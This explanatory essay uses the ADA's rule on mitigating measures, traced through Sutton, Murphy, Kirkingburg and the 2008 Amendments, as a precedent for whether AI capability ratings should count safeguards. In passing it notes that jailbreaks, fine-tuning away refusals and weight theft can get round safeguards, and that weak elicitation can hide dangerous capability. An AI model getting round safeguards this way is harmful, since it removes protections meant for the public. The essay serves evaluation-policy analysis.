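# Should dangerous-capability ratings of AI count safeguards? The Americans with Disabilities Act's mitigating-measures rule as a precedent

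## What the two kinds of rating are for

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 is a United States federal law that prohibits discrimination against people with disabilities. Most of its protections cover only people who meet the Act's definition of disability, so they depend on how courts and employers classify a person. Companies and governments that assess advanced AI also classify systems, rating how much each could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. A high rating brings duties for the company that built the system.

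Disability law and AI capability ratings both have to settle whether a classification that triggers duties should describe a person or system with corrections or without them. A person with hearing loss may wear a hearing aid, and an AI system may refuse dangerous requests or sit behind a filter that blocks them. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court held that disability should be judged with a person's corrections taken into account. Congress rejected that holding by name in 2008, in amendments to what is now the *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended*, for corrections other than ordinary eyeglasses and contact lenses. The ADA has no legal force over AI ratings, but it is useful as a worked-out answer to a question of the same form.

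### Who the ADA covers

Title I of the Act bars employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating against a qualified person on the basis of disability in hiring, promotion, dismissal, pay, training or other terms of work. The statute, as it stands in the Department of Labor's *Titles I and V of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990*, defines discrimination to include refusing a reasonable accommodation, such as a changed schedule or modified equipment, unless providing it would mean significant difficulty or expense. It also includes using a hiring test that screens out people with disabilities, unless the employer can show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

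A person can qualify as having a disability under the Act in any one of three ways. They may have an actual disability, which is a physical or mental impairment that "substantially limits" one or more "major life activities". They may have a record of such an impairment, such as a cancer that is now cured or an old, mistaken diagnosis of a learning disability. Or an employer may regard them as having an impairment, for example by firing them over a real or supposed bipolar disorder. The third way requires no limitation, but it excludes impairments that are both minor and likely to last six months or less, and it gives no right to accommodation.

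The dispute over corrections therefore depends on the meaning of "substantially limits a major life activity". Major life activities include seeing, hearing, walking, learning and working, as well as bodily functions such as those of the endocrine system, which diabetes affects. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title I, explains "substantially limits" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions* (2011). The person is compared with most people in the general population, and the impairment need not prevent or severely restrict the activity. The comparison is based on how the person performs the activity, rather than what they achieve. Someone with a learning disability may do very well at university and still be substantially limited in learning, because reading and writing take them much more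 time or effort.

Lawyers call a correction of this kind a mitigating measure. The term covers anything that reduces the effects of an impairment, such as medication, a hearing aid or a learned habit. A person who seems to have little or no limitation with a hearing aid may be unable to hear a conversation without it.

### Coverage and the questions after it

The coverage question is whether a person has a disability as the Act defines it. A person who is covered can still lose the case, because the employer may have done nothing wrong. The person must also be qualified, meaning able to perform the essential functions of the job with or without reasonable accommodation. If the claim is about a refused accommodation, the person must have needed it because of the disability. The employer may also raise the defence of direct threat.

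Under the EEOC's regulations, a direct threat is a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate or reduce. The regulations include harm to the worker, although the statute mentions only harm to others. An employer who relies on this defence has to assess the individual's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence. The employer must consider how long the risk lasts, how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it might occur.

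The ADA treats mitigating measures differently at these stages. Suppose an applicant for a job operating heavy machinery has epilepsy, and medication prevents the seizures. Coverage depends on how the epilepsy would affect the applicant without medication, and untreated epilepsy easily qualifies as a disability. The direct-threat assessment takes the medication into account, since it may be what makes the applicant safe to hire. The EEOC's *Questions and Answers on the Final Rule Implementing the ADA Amendments Act* says that the bar on considering a measure's benefits applies only to the definition of disability, and that every other determination can consider both its good and its bad effects. An employer cannot require anyone to use a mitigating measure, but an applicant who goes without one may for that reason be unqualified or a direct threat.

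American disability law uses both kinds of rating. It ignores corrections when deciding who may bring a claim and counts them when deciding what the employer had to do. It ignores them at the first step because, since 2008, coverage has been meant to be a low bar that doesn't demand extensive analysis, so that a case can move on to whether discrimination took place. The rule is limited to that purpose. According to the EEOC, it does not change who qualifies for workers' compensation or for federal and state disability benefits, which use other definitions.

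### How an AI rating works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can do tasks that could contribute to serious harm. Evaluators give a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, tasks such as answering technical questions about pathogens or breaking into a practice network. They compare its scores with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer or a regulator has set in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer takes on duties, usually to protect the model more strongly against misuse and theft.

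METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of which set such capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have robust safeguards before it deploys such a model, and suitable security while it develops one. A further threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans a release.

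Like the coverage question, the threshold determines whether the duties apply. Whether the safeguards are good enough is a separate question, and an evaluator who counts them when scoring against the threshold has already partly answered it.

A safeguard is any measure that makes an AI system less likely to help with or cause harm, such as a classifier (a second, smaller program) that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes. Scaffolding is software around a model that increases what it can do by giving it tools, memory or repeated attempts. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a calculator app that improves a model's mathematics.

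Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by rewriting a badly worded prompt or allowing ten tries instead of one. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, says elicitation should accurately measure the full range of abilities that can likely be attained. The ADA has a rule with a similar aim for job tests. Under the Department of Labor's text of the Act, an employer must choose and run a test so that it reflects the skill in question and not the applicant's impaired sight, speech or manual control, unless the test is supposed to measure those.

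A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model with its safeguards absent or removed, for example by putting questions about a pathogen to a version that never refuses. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the system with its safeguards in place, for example by putting the same questions to the public chat service. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests in a single process, so there may be no earlier, unguarded version to test. In that case, developers have to make a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

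Two ratings of "the same model" can be ratings of different things, because sources define "model" differently. Bengio and colleagues use "model" for the trained program alone and "system" for the program together with its interface, filters and other parts. Bowen and colleagues allow "model" to include filters and scaffolding. Under the EU code, an assessment of a "model" generally covers several versions of it, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards.

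### Capability, propensity and risk

The choice between the two tests involves three properties that people easily confuse. Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws this contrast in much the same words. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in use. A model might be able to write working malware but decline nearly every request for it. The remaining risk depends on who can access the model, how persistently they try to get it to comply, and how much damage the malware would do.

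Capability and propensity differ in their mathematics as well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, begin from a formula that is standard in educational testing. The probability that a system succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. More ability never lowers it.

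With a propensity, there can be too much as well as too little. Each task therefore gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the formula becomes, leaving aside an adjustment to the slope for narrow bands,

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely inside the band and falls away on both sides. The paper's illustration is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system goes wrong by taking the sure money and a reckless one by chasing the $500.

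Refusal seems to fit the second formula, since a model can refuse too little and help with harm, or refuse too much and fail at harmless work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured milder traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, in six families of language models. They found that capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. That is decent evidence that the two are separate quantities, but the study did not test refusal, so it is still unclear how well anyone can measure a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

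The same paper criticises common propensity tests for mixing propensity up with capability or with refusal mechanisms. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and let refusals lower a capability score. For example, a hypothetical model that could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions on a dangerous subject, but refuses nine in ten whether or not it knows the answer, would score 8. An evaluator who sees only that score cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to give it, and the difference matters a good deal if someone later finds a way round the refusals.

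Some definitions of capability leave open which score is right. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". If having the filter switched on counts as one of those conditions, the filtered system lacks the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stricter account from Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, the refusing model keeps its capability in full. The disagreement resembles the one over hearing aids, and readers can miss it when a definition looks purely technical.

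Safeguards act mostly on propensity and risk. Training a model to refuse changes its propensity. A filter outside the model changes what reaches the user but not the model's own capability or propensity. Access limits and user monitoring make harm less likely by changing who can use the system and what they can do without being caught or stopped. In each case the underlying capability may remain intact and become usable again if the safeguard fails. A measure that actually removed dangerous knowledge from a model would lower its capability as well, and a pre-mitigation test should show the drop. Scaffolding and elicitation, by contrast, raise the capability that evaluators observe.

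In these terms, a pre-mitigation evaluation is meant to measure capability, and a post-mitigation evaluation is meant to measure how the system behaves with its safeguards, which is part of risk. The ADA's stages differ in a similar way. Whether a person is covered depends on what the impairment would do if left uncorrected, while whether the person poses a direct threat depends on the likelihood and severity of harm as things stand.

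### What each result is good for

For Bowen and colleagues, a pre-mitigation result estimates the harm that someone with unrestricted access could do. Such access is not far-fetched. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards, or may strip out refusals by further training. A thief may copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A post-mitigation result estimates the harm that someone could do through the restricted service, and so bears on whether the developer can safely offer it. The paper argues that developers should report both, because the right decision depends on the combination:

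| | Guarded system refuses reliably | Guarded system often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without safeguards find no dangerous capability | Probably safe to offer as a service or to publish the weights | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before a stronger model arrives |
| Tests without safeguards find a dangerous capability | May be safe as a restricted service; the weights need protection from theft | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

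The developer of a model in the lower left cell learns something different from each test. Publishing the weights might look harmless if only the post-mitigation result were known, while the pre-mitigation result alone would not show whether a service with safeguards was acceptable.

Both results can show only the harm that testers managed to produce. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a good post-mitigation result may not last. On the pre-mitigation side, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A dangerous model can therefore end up in the top row of the table if testers don't try hard enough to elicit its capabilities.

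## How the Supreme Court counted corrective measures in 1999

The rule that coverage ignores corrections dates from 2008. For the nine years before that, federal courts counted corrections when deciding who had a disability, as well as at the later stages of a case. The change came on 22 June 1999, when the Supreme Court decided three cases about workers whose glasses, medication or brains compensated for an impairment. All four workers lost, though one lost on a different ground.

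### Two pilots and two eye tests

The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.* (1999) were twin sisters, Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton, who were severely short-sighted. Each had uncorrected vision of 20/200 or worse in the right eye and 20/400 or worse in the left. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read letters that someone with normal sight can read from 200 feet. Without lenses, the sisters could not see well enough to drive, watch television or shop in public stores. With glasses or contact lenses, they saw 20/20 or better and, according to their complaint, functioned the same as people without the impairment.

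In 1992 they applied to United to become airline pilots. They met its basic requirements for age, education, experience and federal certification, and both were already flying for regional commuter airlines, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. United invited them to interviews and flight simulator tests, then told them the invitation had been a mistake because they did not meet its requirement of uncorrected vision of 20/100 or better.

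A federal court in Colorado dismissed the sisters' lawsuit before anyone had presented evidence. The appeals court agreed, and so did the Supreme Court, by seven votes to two. The justices took the complaint's factual claims as true, including the claim that lenses gave the sisters perfect vision. They concluded from this that the sisters had no disability, even though United had found them unfit for the job based on their vision without lenses. Because the Act therefore did not cover the sisters, no court decided whether United had a good reason for its vision rule.

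Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with Justice Stephen Breyer, wrote that if United turned the sisters away because of what they could not see without glasses, it was fair for a court to use their uncorrected vision too. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, saw no need for the court's test to match the airline's. On her reading, employers may prefer some physical attributes, such as a certain height, build or singing voice, and may even reject people for an impairment, as long as they do not regard it as substantially limiting. The sisters' other claim, that United regarded them as disabled, also failed, because United had ruled them out of one job, "global airline pilot", and they could still work as regional pilots or pilot instructors.

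### The majority's argument and the dissent's replies

In their guidance, the EEOC and the Department of Justice told courts to assess disability without regard to mitigating measures. O'Connor held that the Act's text did not allow this reading. She relied on the grammar of the definition, its focus on the individual, the side effects of treatment, and a statistic Congress included in the Act.

The Act covers an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity, and O'Connor read the present tense to mean that the person must be limited now. Someone who "might", "could" or "would" be limited without treatment does not qualify. On this view, a person whose medication corrects an impairment still has it, but it no longer limits them.

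Stevens answered that the rest of the definition also covers people with a record of a limiting impairment, including someone whose serious hearing loss doctors have completely cured. Under the majority's rule, he argued, that person would be protected, while a woman who had worn a hearing aid all her life might not be. He read the definition as a whole to cover anyone whose impairment, before any treatment, limits them or once did. O'Connor's reading fits the words of the first part more easily, and one could argue that Congress added the "record" part because the first covers only present limits. But it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted to protect someone who no longer needs a hearing aid and exclude someone who still does.

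O'Connor also noted that the Act defines disability "with respect to an individual". If courts had to ignore treatment, she wrote, they would often have to speculate about how the person would be without it, and would rely on general information about the diagnosis. In her example, almost anyone with diabetes would become seriously ill without monitoring their blood sugar and taking insulin, so courts would almost certainly find all diabetics disabled, including those whose illness does not impair their daily activities.

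Stevens argued in dissent that a person's untreated condition can be assessed just as individually as the treated one. Anyone could test the sisters' eyesight as easily without their glasses as with them. He added that the majority's rule encouraged group treatment, because it let an employer reject everyone with uncorrected vision worse than 20/100 without looking at what any of them could do. He was right about eyesight, but nobody can safely take a worker off epilepsy medication to run a similar test. A court would have to rely on medical history or on what doctors know about the disease in general. O'Connor's worry about guesswork therefore has more force for diabetes and epilepsy than for the sisters' eyesight.

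O'Connor noted that some treatments have harmful side effects, citing antipsychotic drugs that can cause painful seizures and a Parkinson's drug that can damage the liver. If courts had to imagine everyone untreated, she reasoned, they would have to ignore these harms as well, however severe. Stevens replied in a footnote that most people whose medicine substantially limits them would also be substantially limited without it, so they would be covered anyway. For the few who would not, a court could treat the side effects as symptoms of the underlying condition. A legislature can also avoid the problem by telling courts to disregard only the benefits of a treatment, as Congress did in 2008.

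O'Connor's last argument, which she called critical, relied on a finding at the start of the Act that "some 43,000,000 Americans" have disabilities. A count of everyone with a health condition that impairs normal functioning, treated or not, came to more than 160 million. Over 100 million people needed corrective lenses, about 50 million had high blood pressure and more than 28 million had impaired hearing. She argued that Congress would have cited a much larger number if it had meant to cover people whose impairments are under control.

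O'Connor also tried to work out where the 43 million figure came from. A 1988 report by the National Council on Disability had counted 37.3 million people who had difficulty with basic physical activities such as seeing, hearing or walking. The government survey behind that count assessed people's sight and hearing with glasses or hearing aids if they usually used them. It left out children under 15, people in institutions and people with mental disabilities, and O'Connor thought that adding these groups probably explained the other 5.7 million. If so, Congress took its figure from a count that assessed people with their corrective devices.

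Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the majority and wrote separately to stress another of Congress's findings, which described people with disabilities as a "discrete and insular minority" with a history of unequal treatment and little political power. She did not think people with poor eyesight or a daily prescription fit that description, because they are found in every social and economic class.

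Stevens conceded that Congress might not have foreseen that its definition could reach two or three times 43 million people, and that one could reasonably argue for an exception for someone who merely needs glasses. But he denied that the figure was a cap, since the Act also protects people with only a record of disability and people whom employers wrongly regard as disabled, and the count did not include them. He also noted that the studies behind the figure listed diabetes and high blood pressure among disabling conditions, although the majority's rule would exclude many people who had them. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a survey can list diabetes as a cause of disability and still count only the diabetics whom treatment has not fully helped. O'Connor's reconstruction of the figure is plausible, but she relied heavily on it while admitting that its exact source was unclear.

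Stevens had more direct evidence of what Congress intended. The House Committee on Education and Labor had written that a hard-of-hearing person is substantially limited in hearing even if a hearing aid corrects the loss, and that people with epilepsy or diabetes are covered even if medication controls the effects. The Senate report and the House Judiciary Committee's report also said to assess people without regard to mitigating measures. The three agencies that had interpreted the Act agreed, as did eight of the nine federal courts of appeals that had considered the question. O'Connor declined to look at the committee reports because she found the text clear, which is hard to reconcile with eight appeals courts having read it the other way.

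The two sides also disagreed about how the majority's rule would affect people with artificial limbs. Stevens feared that it would strip protection from wounded veterans who, with prostheses and physical therapy, manage daily life as efficiently as "an average couch potato". O'Connor replied that using a device does not by itself end a disability, because someone with a prosthetic leg or a wheelchair may get about well and still be substantially limited in walking or running. Stevens accepted that this was true of some people, but thought that many others were barely limited after treatment but still lost jobs because of employers' stereotypes.

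Stevens also thought the majority had exaggerated the stakes of the coverage question. Coverage only lets a person bring a claim, which can still fail on qualification, business necessity or safety. He said he would have accepted a narrow definition if a broad one risked forcing United to hire dangerous pilots, but these later stages already dealt with that risk. The law against age discrimination covers everyone aged 40 or over, and the law against race and sex discrimination covers the whole workforce. If this is right, employers would have to explain some decisions and defend some lawsuits under a definition that is too broad, but one that is too narrow leaves people with no remedy even against an employer acting on "irrational fear".

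Breyer described the choice similarly in his own short dissent. He wrote that any line would either cover some people Congress may not have wanted to protect, such as those who wear ordinary eyeglasses, or exclude people it certainly did want to protect, such as those who take medicine for epilepsy. He preferred the first error, and suggested that the EEOC could correct it by excluding some people who wear glasses. Congress later adopted much the same compromise.

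### Blood pressure medication and an adapted brain

*Murphy v. United Parcel Service* applied the new rule to medication. Vaughn Murphy had had high blood pressure since he was ten. Untreated, it was about 250/160. His doctor testified that with medication he functioned normally in everyday life. UPS hired him as a mechanic in August 1994. The job included driving commercial vehicles, and federal rules required drivers to have a health certificate. His blood pressure measured 186/124, too high for the certificate, but he received one by mistake. When UPS noticed the error, it asked for a retest, which gave readings of 160/102 and 164/104. UPS fired him in October.

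The lower courts had found that Murphy was not substantially limited when medicated, and he did not ask the Supreme Court to review that finding. The justices therefore decided only that he should be assessed in his medicated state. They left open whether someone in his position might still qualify because of limits that persist despite treatment, or because of its side effects. They also found that UPS did not regard him as disabled. It thought only that he could not do mechanic jobs that involved driving commercial vehicles, and he had spent over 22 years in mechanic jobs that required no certificate. Stevens dissented again, arguing that Murphy would probably have been in hospital without medication.

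United had tested the Sutton sisters without their lenses, but Murphy's blood pressure readings at UPS were far below his untreated level, so UPS seems to have judged him with his medication, as the Court did. He still failed the employer's health standard without qualifying as disabled under the Act, because the federal driving rules could exclude him at a blood pressure that left his daily life almost normal. Assessing a person in the same state for both purposes does not close this gap if the two thresholds are far apart.

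The remaining case, *Albertsons, Inc. v. Kirkingburg* (1999), concerned a correction that nobody had prescribed. Hallie Kirkingburg, a truck driver, had 20/200 vision in his left eye because of amblyopia, or "lazy eye", which lenses cannot correct, so in effect he saw with one eye. Federal rules required commercial drivers to have corrected vision of at least 20/40 in each eye. Albertsons, a grocery chain, hired him in 1990 after a doctor wrongly certified that he met this standard. He had more than a decade of driving experience and did well in the company's road test. After a correct examination in 1992, he applied for a waiver under a new federal programme, but Albertsons fired him for failing the basic standard and refused to rehire him after he received the waiver.

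According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief in the case, Kirkingburg had learned to make up for the lack of a second good eye by judging depth from cues that one eye can pick up. His optometrist testified that he could drive a commercial vehicle as well as someone with standard vision in both eyes. The appeals court accepted that his brain had unconsciously adapted in this way, but held that he had a disability anyway because he saw in a significantly different manner from most people.

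Justice David Souter, writing for the Supreme Court, thought the appeals court had been too quick to find a substantial limit, because a difference in how someone sees is not necessarily one. He also wrote that a court could not disregard how Kirkingburg's brain had compensated for his impaired vision. The Court had just held in *Sutton* that mitigating measures count, and Souter saw "no principled basis" for treating medicines and devices differently from adjustments that the body makes, consciously or not.

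Souter gave little more explanation than that, but the conclusion follows from O'Connor's reading of the statute. If coverage depends only on how well a person functions now, the source of the improvement makes no difference. It would be strange for a driver to lose coverage because a device helped him judge distance, but keep it if his brain made the same correction. A court that ignored corrections would also have reason to treat devices and the brain's own adjustments alike, and the appeals court for New York had held in 1998 that a person's own accommodations do not count against a claim of disability. Souter did not discuss one practical difference. People can take off their glasses for an eye test, but Kirkingburg could not switch off habits of seeing that he had relied on all his life, so no test could have directly measured how well he would have seen without them.

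Souter expected that people with sight in one eye would "ordinarily" meet the Act's definition of disability, but each would have to prove how much depth perception and visual field they had lost, and the record contained no such evidence for Kirkingburg. The Court said it did not need to decide whether he was disabled to resolve the case, and Stevens and Breyer did not join the part of the opinion on disability. All nine justices agreed that he lost because Albertsons could insist on the federal vision standard and did not have to join an experimental waiver scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *The ADA Amendments Act* (2010) overstates the decision by summarising it as a holding that Kirkingburg had no disability.

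### In the lower courts

Within weeks, a federal district judge in Texas applied the new rule in *Todd v. Academy Corp.* (1999). James Todd, who stocked merchandise at a distribution centre, had taken epilepsy medication since he was five. It left him with about one brief seizure a week, which he could feel coming, instead of daily seizures that included severe ones with loss of consciousness. The judge wrote that before *Sutton* a person with epilepsy would have received "nearly automatic" protection, but found that Todd's seizures stopped him from working, walking or talking for at most fifteen seconds a week, and ruled that he had no disability.

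Todd argued that his medication also slowed his thinking. The judge considered this, as *Sutton* required, but found only general evidence about epilepsy drugs and a doctor's impression from one interview that Todd was "somewhat" limited. O'Connor had given side effects as one reason for counting treatment, but they didn't help Todd's case without detailed proof.

The company had dismissed Todd after a week's absence that began with stomach flu. Todd said that from the third day he was having seizures because he had vomited up his medication. By his account, he lost his job over days when the treatment had failed. The judge called the dispute over the cause immaterial, since a person without a disability could not win whatever the cause.

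Mark Arnold's case is a clearer example of an employer rejecting someone because of the treatment itself. Appleton, Wisconsin, offered him a job as a firefighter in 1995, subject to a medical examination. He took medication for epilepsy and had not had a seizure for more than four years. The city's doctor, who was not an epilepsy specialist and had not read the job description, advised against hiring him. The doctor relied on a recommendation for long-distance truck drivers that called for ten years without seizures or medication. A city personnel official testified that the city had stopped considering Arnold because he had been, and still was, on medication for a seizure disorder.

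The safety concern was serious, since a firefighter who passes out in a burning building could easily die and cause a colleague's death. Arnold's epilepsy specialist saw no health or safety reason to exclude him, but agreed that jobs involving lost sleep might be a poor choice. The direct-threat defence exists to resolve this kind of dispute, but the federal court in *Arnold v. City of Appleton, Wis.* (2000) never reached it. Arnold conceded that after *Sutton* he had no actual disability. He argued instead that he had a record of one and that the city regarded him as disabled. On the first argument, the judge found too little evidence that his epilepsy had substantially limited any major life activity. On the second, the judge replied that the city had thought him unfit for only one job.

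Stephen Orr, a pharmacist with diabetes, lost a case in which his job interfered with his treatment. He injected insulin three times a day and had to eat within thirty minutes of each dose. When Wal-Mart hired him for a one-pharmacist store in Nebraska, he understood that he could close the pharmacy for half an hour for lunch. A new manager told him to keep it open. Orr complied for a while and reported several episodes of low blood sugar. He then resumed closing for lunch and lost his job.

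In *Orr v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that *Sutton* barred it from considering what could happen if Orr failed to treat his diabetes. The court was required to assess his condition with insulin and diet, and it found that he had no disability. Judge Donald Lay argued in dissent that the court didn't need to speculate, because Orr's symptoms showed what had already happened when he could not eat on schedule. Lay's argument was stronger, because the majority assessed Orr as if he were following a routine that, by his account, Wal-Mart's rule had stopped him from following. The majority added in a footnote that if Orr had shown a disability, Wal-Mart could have argued that working without a proper meal break was a direct threat to his own health.

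That footnote shows the problem many plaintiffs faced. To win, they now had to show that, with treatment, they were both ill enough to have a disability and well enough to do the job safely. Someone who uses a wheelchair and works at a desk can meet both requirements, which was O'Connor's point about prostheses. Meeting both is much harder for someone with epilepsy or diabetes, because successful treatment may leave few limits of any kind. The disability-rights group DREDF (2012) complained that people lucky enough to find a treatment that made them more able to work often lost the Act's protection as a result.

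*Both "Too Sick and Not Sick Enough"* (Kohrman, 2023) describes the case of Gary Branham, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) employee with insulin-treated diabetes who applied to become a criminal investigator. He sued under the Rehabilitation Act, an older law with the same definition of disability. The trial judge noted that Branham was in a "double-bind" because he stressed the gravity of his diabetes to show a disability and its excellent control to show that he was safe. The IRS argued the opposite on both points, claiming that he was too healthy for the law to cover yet sick enough to be a direct threat (American Diabetes Association, 2023). The judge ruled for the IRS, but in December 2004 the Seventh Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case back for a jury to hear.

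Other people with diabetes also got past the coverage question, as Branham did. Kohrman lists appeals court decisions in favour of diabetic workers, including one that accepted a substantial limit on eating. *Sutton* was not the cause of every defeat, because in 2002 the Supreme Court separately told courts to apply a "demanding standard" when deciding how severe a limitation had to be. But the rule on treatment made it risky for plaintiffs to describe their health positively. A UPS delivery driver who used insulin persuaded a jury that the company had broken the law, but he had agreed under questioning that, with proper monitoring, diabetes did not limit him in any way. In 2005 the appeals court cited this testimony as an admission that he had no disability, and upheld a ruling that overturned the verdict.

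## How Congress excluded corrective measures in 2008

Congress replaced the Supreme Court's rule with the ADA Amendments Act of 2008. The Senate passed the bill on 11 September 2008, the House passed it six days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 25 September. The Act applies only to employers' conduct on or after 1 January 2009, so it came too late for workers such as Stephen Orr, the pharmacist with diabetes.

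Congress kept the basic definition of disability, an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, but told courts to read it differently. The 2008 Act's stated purposes include rejecting the holding in *Sutton* that courts should count corrective measures, and rejecting the "demanding standard" for severity that the Court had set in 2002. Congress also removed two passages from the ADA's opening findings from which courts could have inferred a limit on coverage. One was the figure of 43 million Americans with disabilities, which Justice O'Connor had called critical to her argument. The other was the description of people with disabilities as a "discrete and insular minority", which Justice Ginsburg had stressed.

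### The rule and its exceptions

Courts must now decide whether an impairment is substantially limiting "without regard to the ameliorative effects of mitigating measures". "Ameliorative" means improving, so courts disregard only the benefits of a measure. The Act lists examples of these measures in four classes.

One class of excluded measures is medication and physical aids, including prosthetic limbs, hearing aids, cochlear implants, mobility devices and oxygen equipment. A court today would assess Vaughn Murphy, the UPS mechanic, at his untreated blood pressure of about 250/160 and disregard the medication that let him live normally. Another class is assistive technology, which Congress did not define. The EEOC's guidance to its final regulations (2011) gives screen readers and voice-activated software as examples of assistive devices.

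Reasonable accommodations and "auxiliary aids or services", such as interpreters for deaf people and readers for blind people, are a separate category of excluded measures. If Congress had not excluded them, an employer who had given a deaf worker an interpreter might have argued that the worker was no longer limited and so had no right to an interpreter.

The remaining class is "learned behavioral or adaptive neurological modifications", which describes how Hallie Kirkingburg, the truck driver who saw with one eye, had learned to judge depth. The Supreme Court had seen no principled reason to treat such adjustments differently from devices. Congress also treated them alike, but told courts to ignore both.

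The one exception is that courts count the benefits of ordinary eyeglasses and contact lenses, which the Act defines as lenses "intended to fully correct visual acuity or eliminate refractive error". Devices that magnify or otherwise enhance an image are "low-vision devices", and courts ignore their benefits, as they do those of a hearing aid. Two of the bill's sponsors, Steny Hoyer and James Sensenbrenner, explained in a joint statement that the use of ordinary glasses is "not significant enough to warrant protection under the ADA".

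That reason concerns how much glasses matter in people's lives, not how they work. A daily tablet may control someone's blood pressure as completely as lenses correct short sight, yet a court ignores the tablet's effect and counts the effect of the lenses. But the exception solves a practical problem. By the count in *Sutton*, over 100 million Americans needed corrective lenses, and the exception let Congress keep this group, the largest, out of the definition without excluding people with epilepsy or diabetes.

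The EEOC had to decide which glasses count as ordinary. One commenter proposed a cut-off of 20/20 vision with lenses, and another wanted to include anything sold at a walk-in retail eye clinic. The EEOC rejected both because the Act's distinction depends on what the lenses do, not on where they are sold or how they look. Glasses with an outdated prescription may still be ordinary if the right prescription would fully correct the person's sight. Someone who wears ordinary glasses can still have a disability if they see poorly enough with them on.

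Congress gave people who wear glasses a different protection. An employer may not use a hiring test or standard based on uncorrected vision unless it shows that the requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The sisters in *Sutton*, who saw 20/20 with lenses, would still have no actual disability today. Justice Stevens had complained that United could judge them without their glasses while the courts judged them with glasses on. That mismatch can still occur, but United would now have to justify requiring 20/100 uncorrected vision, which no court made it do.

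In a separate clause, Congress told courts to judge an episodic impairment, or one in remission, such as cancer, by how much it limits the person when active. The judge in James Todd's case had ruled against him after finding that his epilepsy limited him for at most fifteen seconds a week. Under the 2008 Act, the judge would have to consider how the epilepsy affected Todd during a seizure, and the EEOC states that it no longer matters how short or rare the active periods are. Under the rule on treatment, the judge would also have to disregard the effect of Todd's medication, which had reduced his seizures from daily to weekly.

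Congress also made the rule on corrections less important in many cases by widening the third way to qualify, which covers people whose employer regards them as having an impairment. They no longer have to show that the employer thought the impairment was substantially limiting. Unless the impairment is both brief and minor, they need only show that the employer acted because of it. Mark Arnold, the would-be firefighter whom a city rejected for taking epilepsy medication, could use this route without proving any limitation. The EEOC expects it to be the main route for people who do not need an accommodation. The rule on corrections matters most to people who do need an accommodation, because they must show an actual disability or a record of one.

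### What the EEOC added

The EEOC proposed regulations in September 2009, received more than 600 comments, and published the final version in March 2011. It added psychotherapy, behavioural therapy and physical therapy to the examples of mitigating measures. Some disability groups also wanted it to list service animals and job coaches. The EEOC saw no need, because these can be forms of reasonable accommodation and the list is open-ended.

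Of the comments, 454 were similar or identical letters on behalf of people with learning disabilities or attention-deficit disorders. These people often compensate through extra effort. In one case before the 2008 Act, a court ruled against a man with a learning disability because his own ways of coping let him read and succeed academically. Under the EEOC's guidance, a court comparing someone with most people should disregard the benefit of therapy, longer study and extra time on tests.

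Courts may still count the bad effects of a measure. Serious side effects from blood pressure medication, for example, can help show a substantial limitation. The EEOC notes that people will seldom need this argument. Someone whose kidneys would barely function without dialysis has a disability for that reason alone, and need not prove that dialysis is a burden. Ignoring the benefits of a measure and allowing courts to count its harms both favour coverage, which fits Congress's instruction to read the definition broadly.

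Employer groups asked what should happen to workers who decline a helpful treatment, and some suggested that these workers should lose their right to accommodation. The EEOC refused to make treatment a condition of coverage. Going without a treatment does not affect whether a person legally has a disability, though it can still count against them at the later stages.

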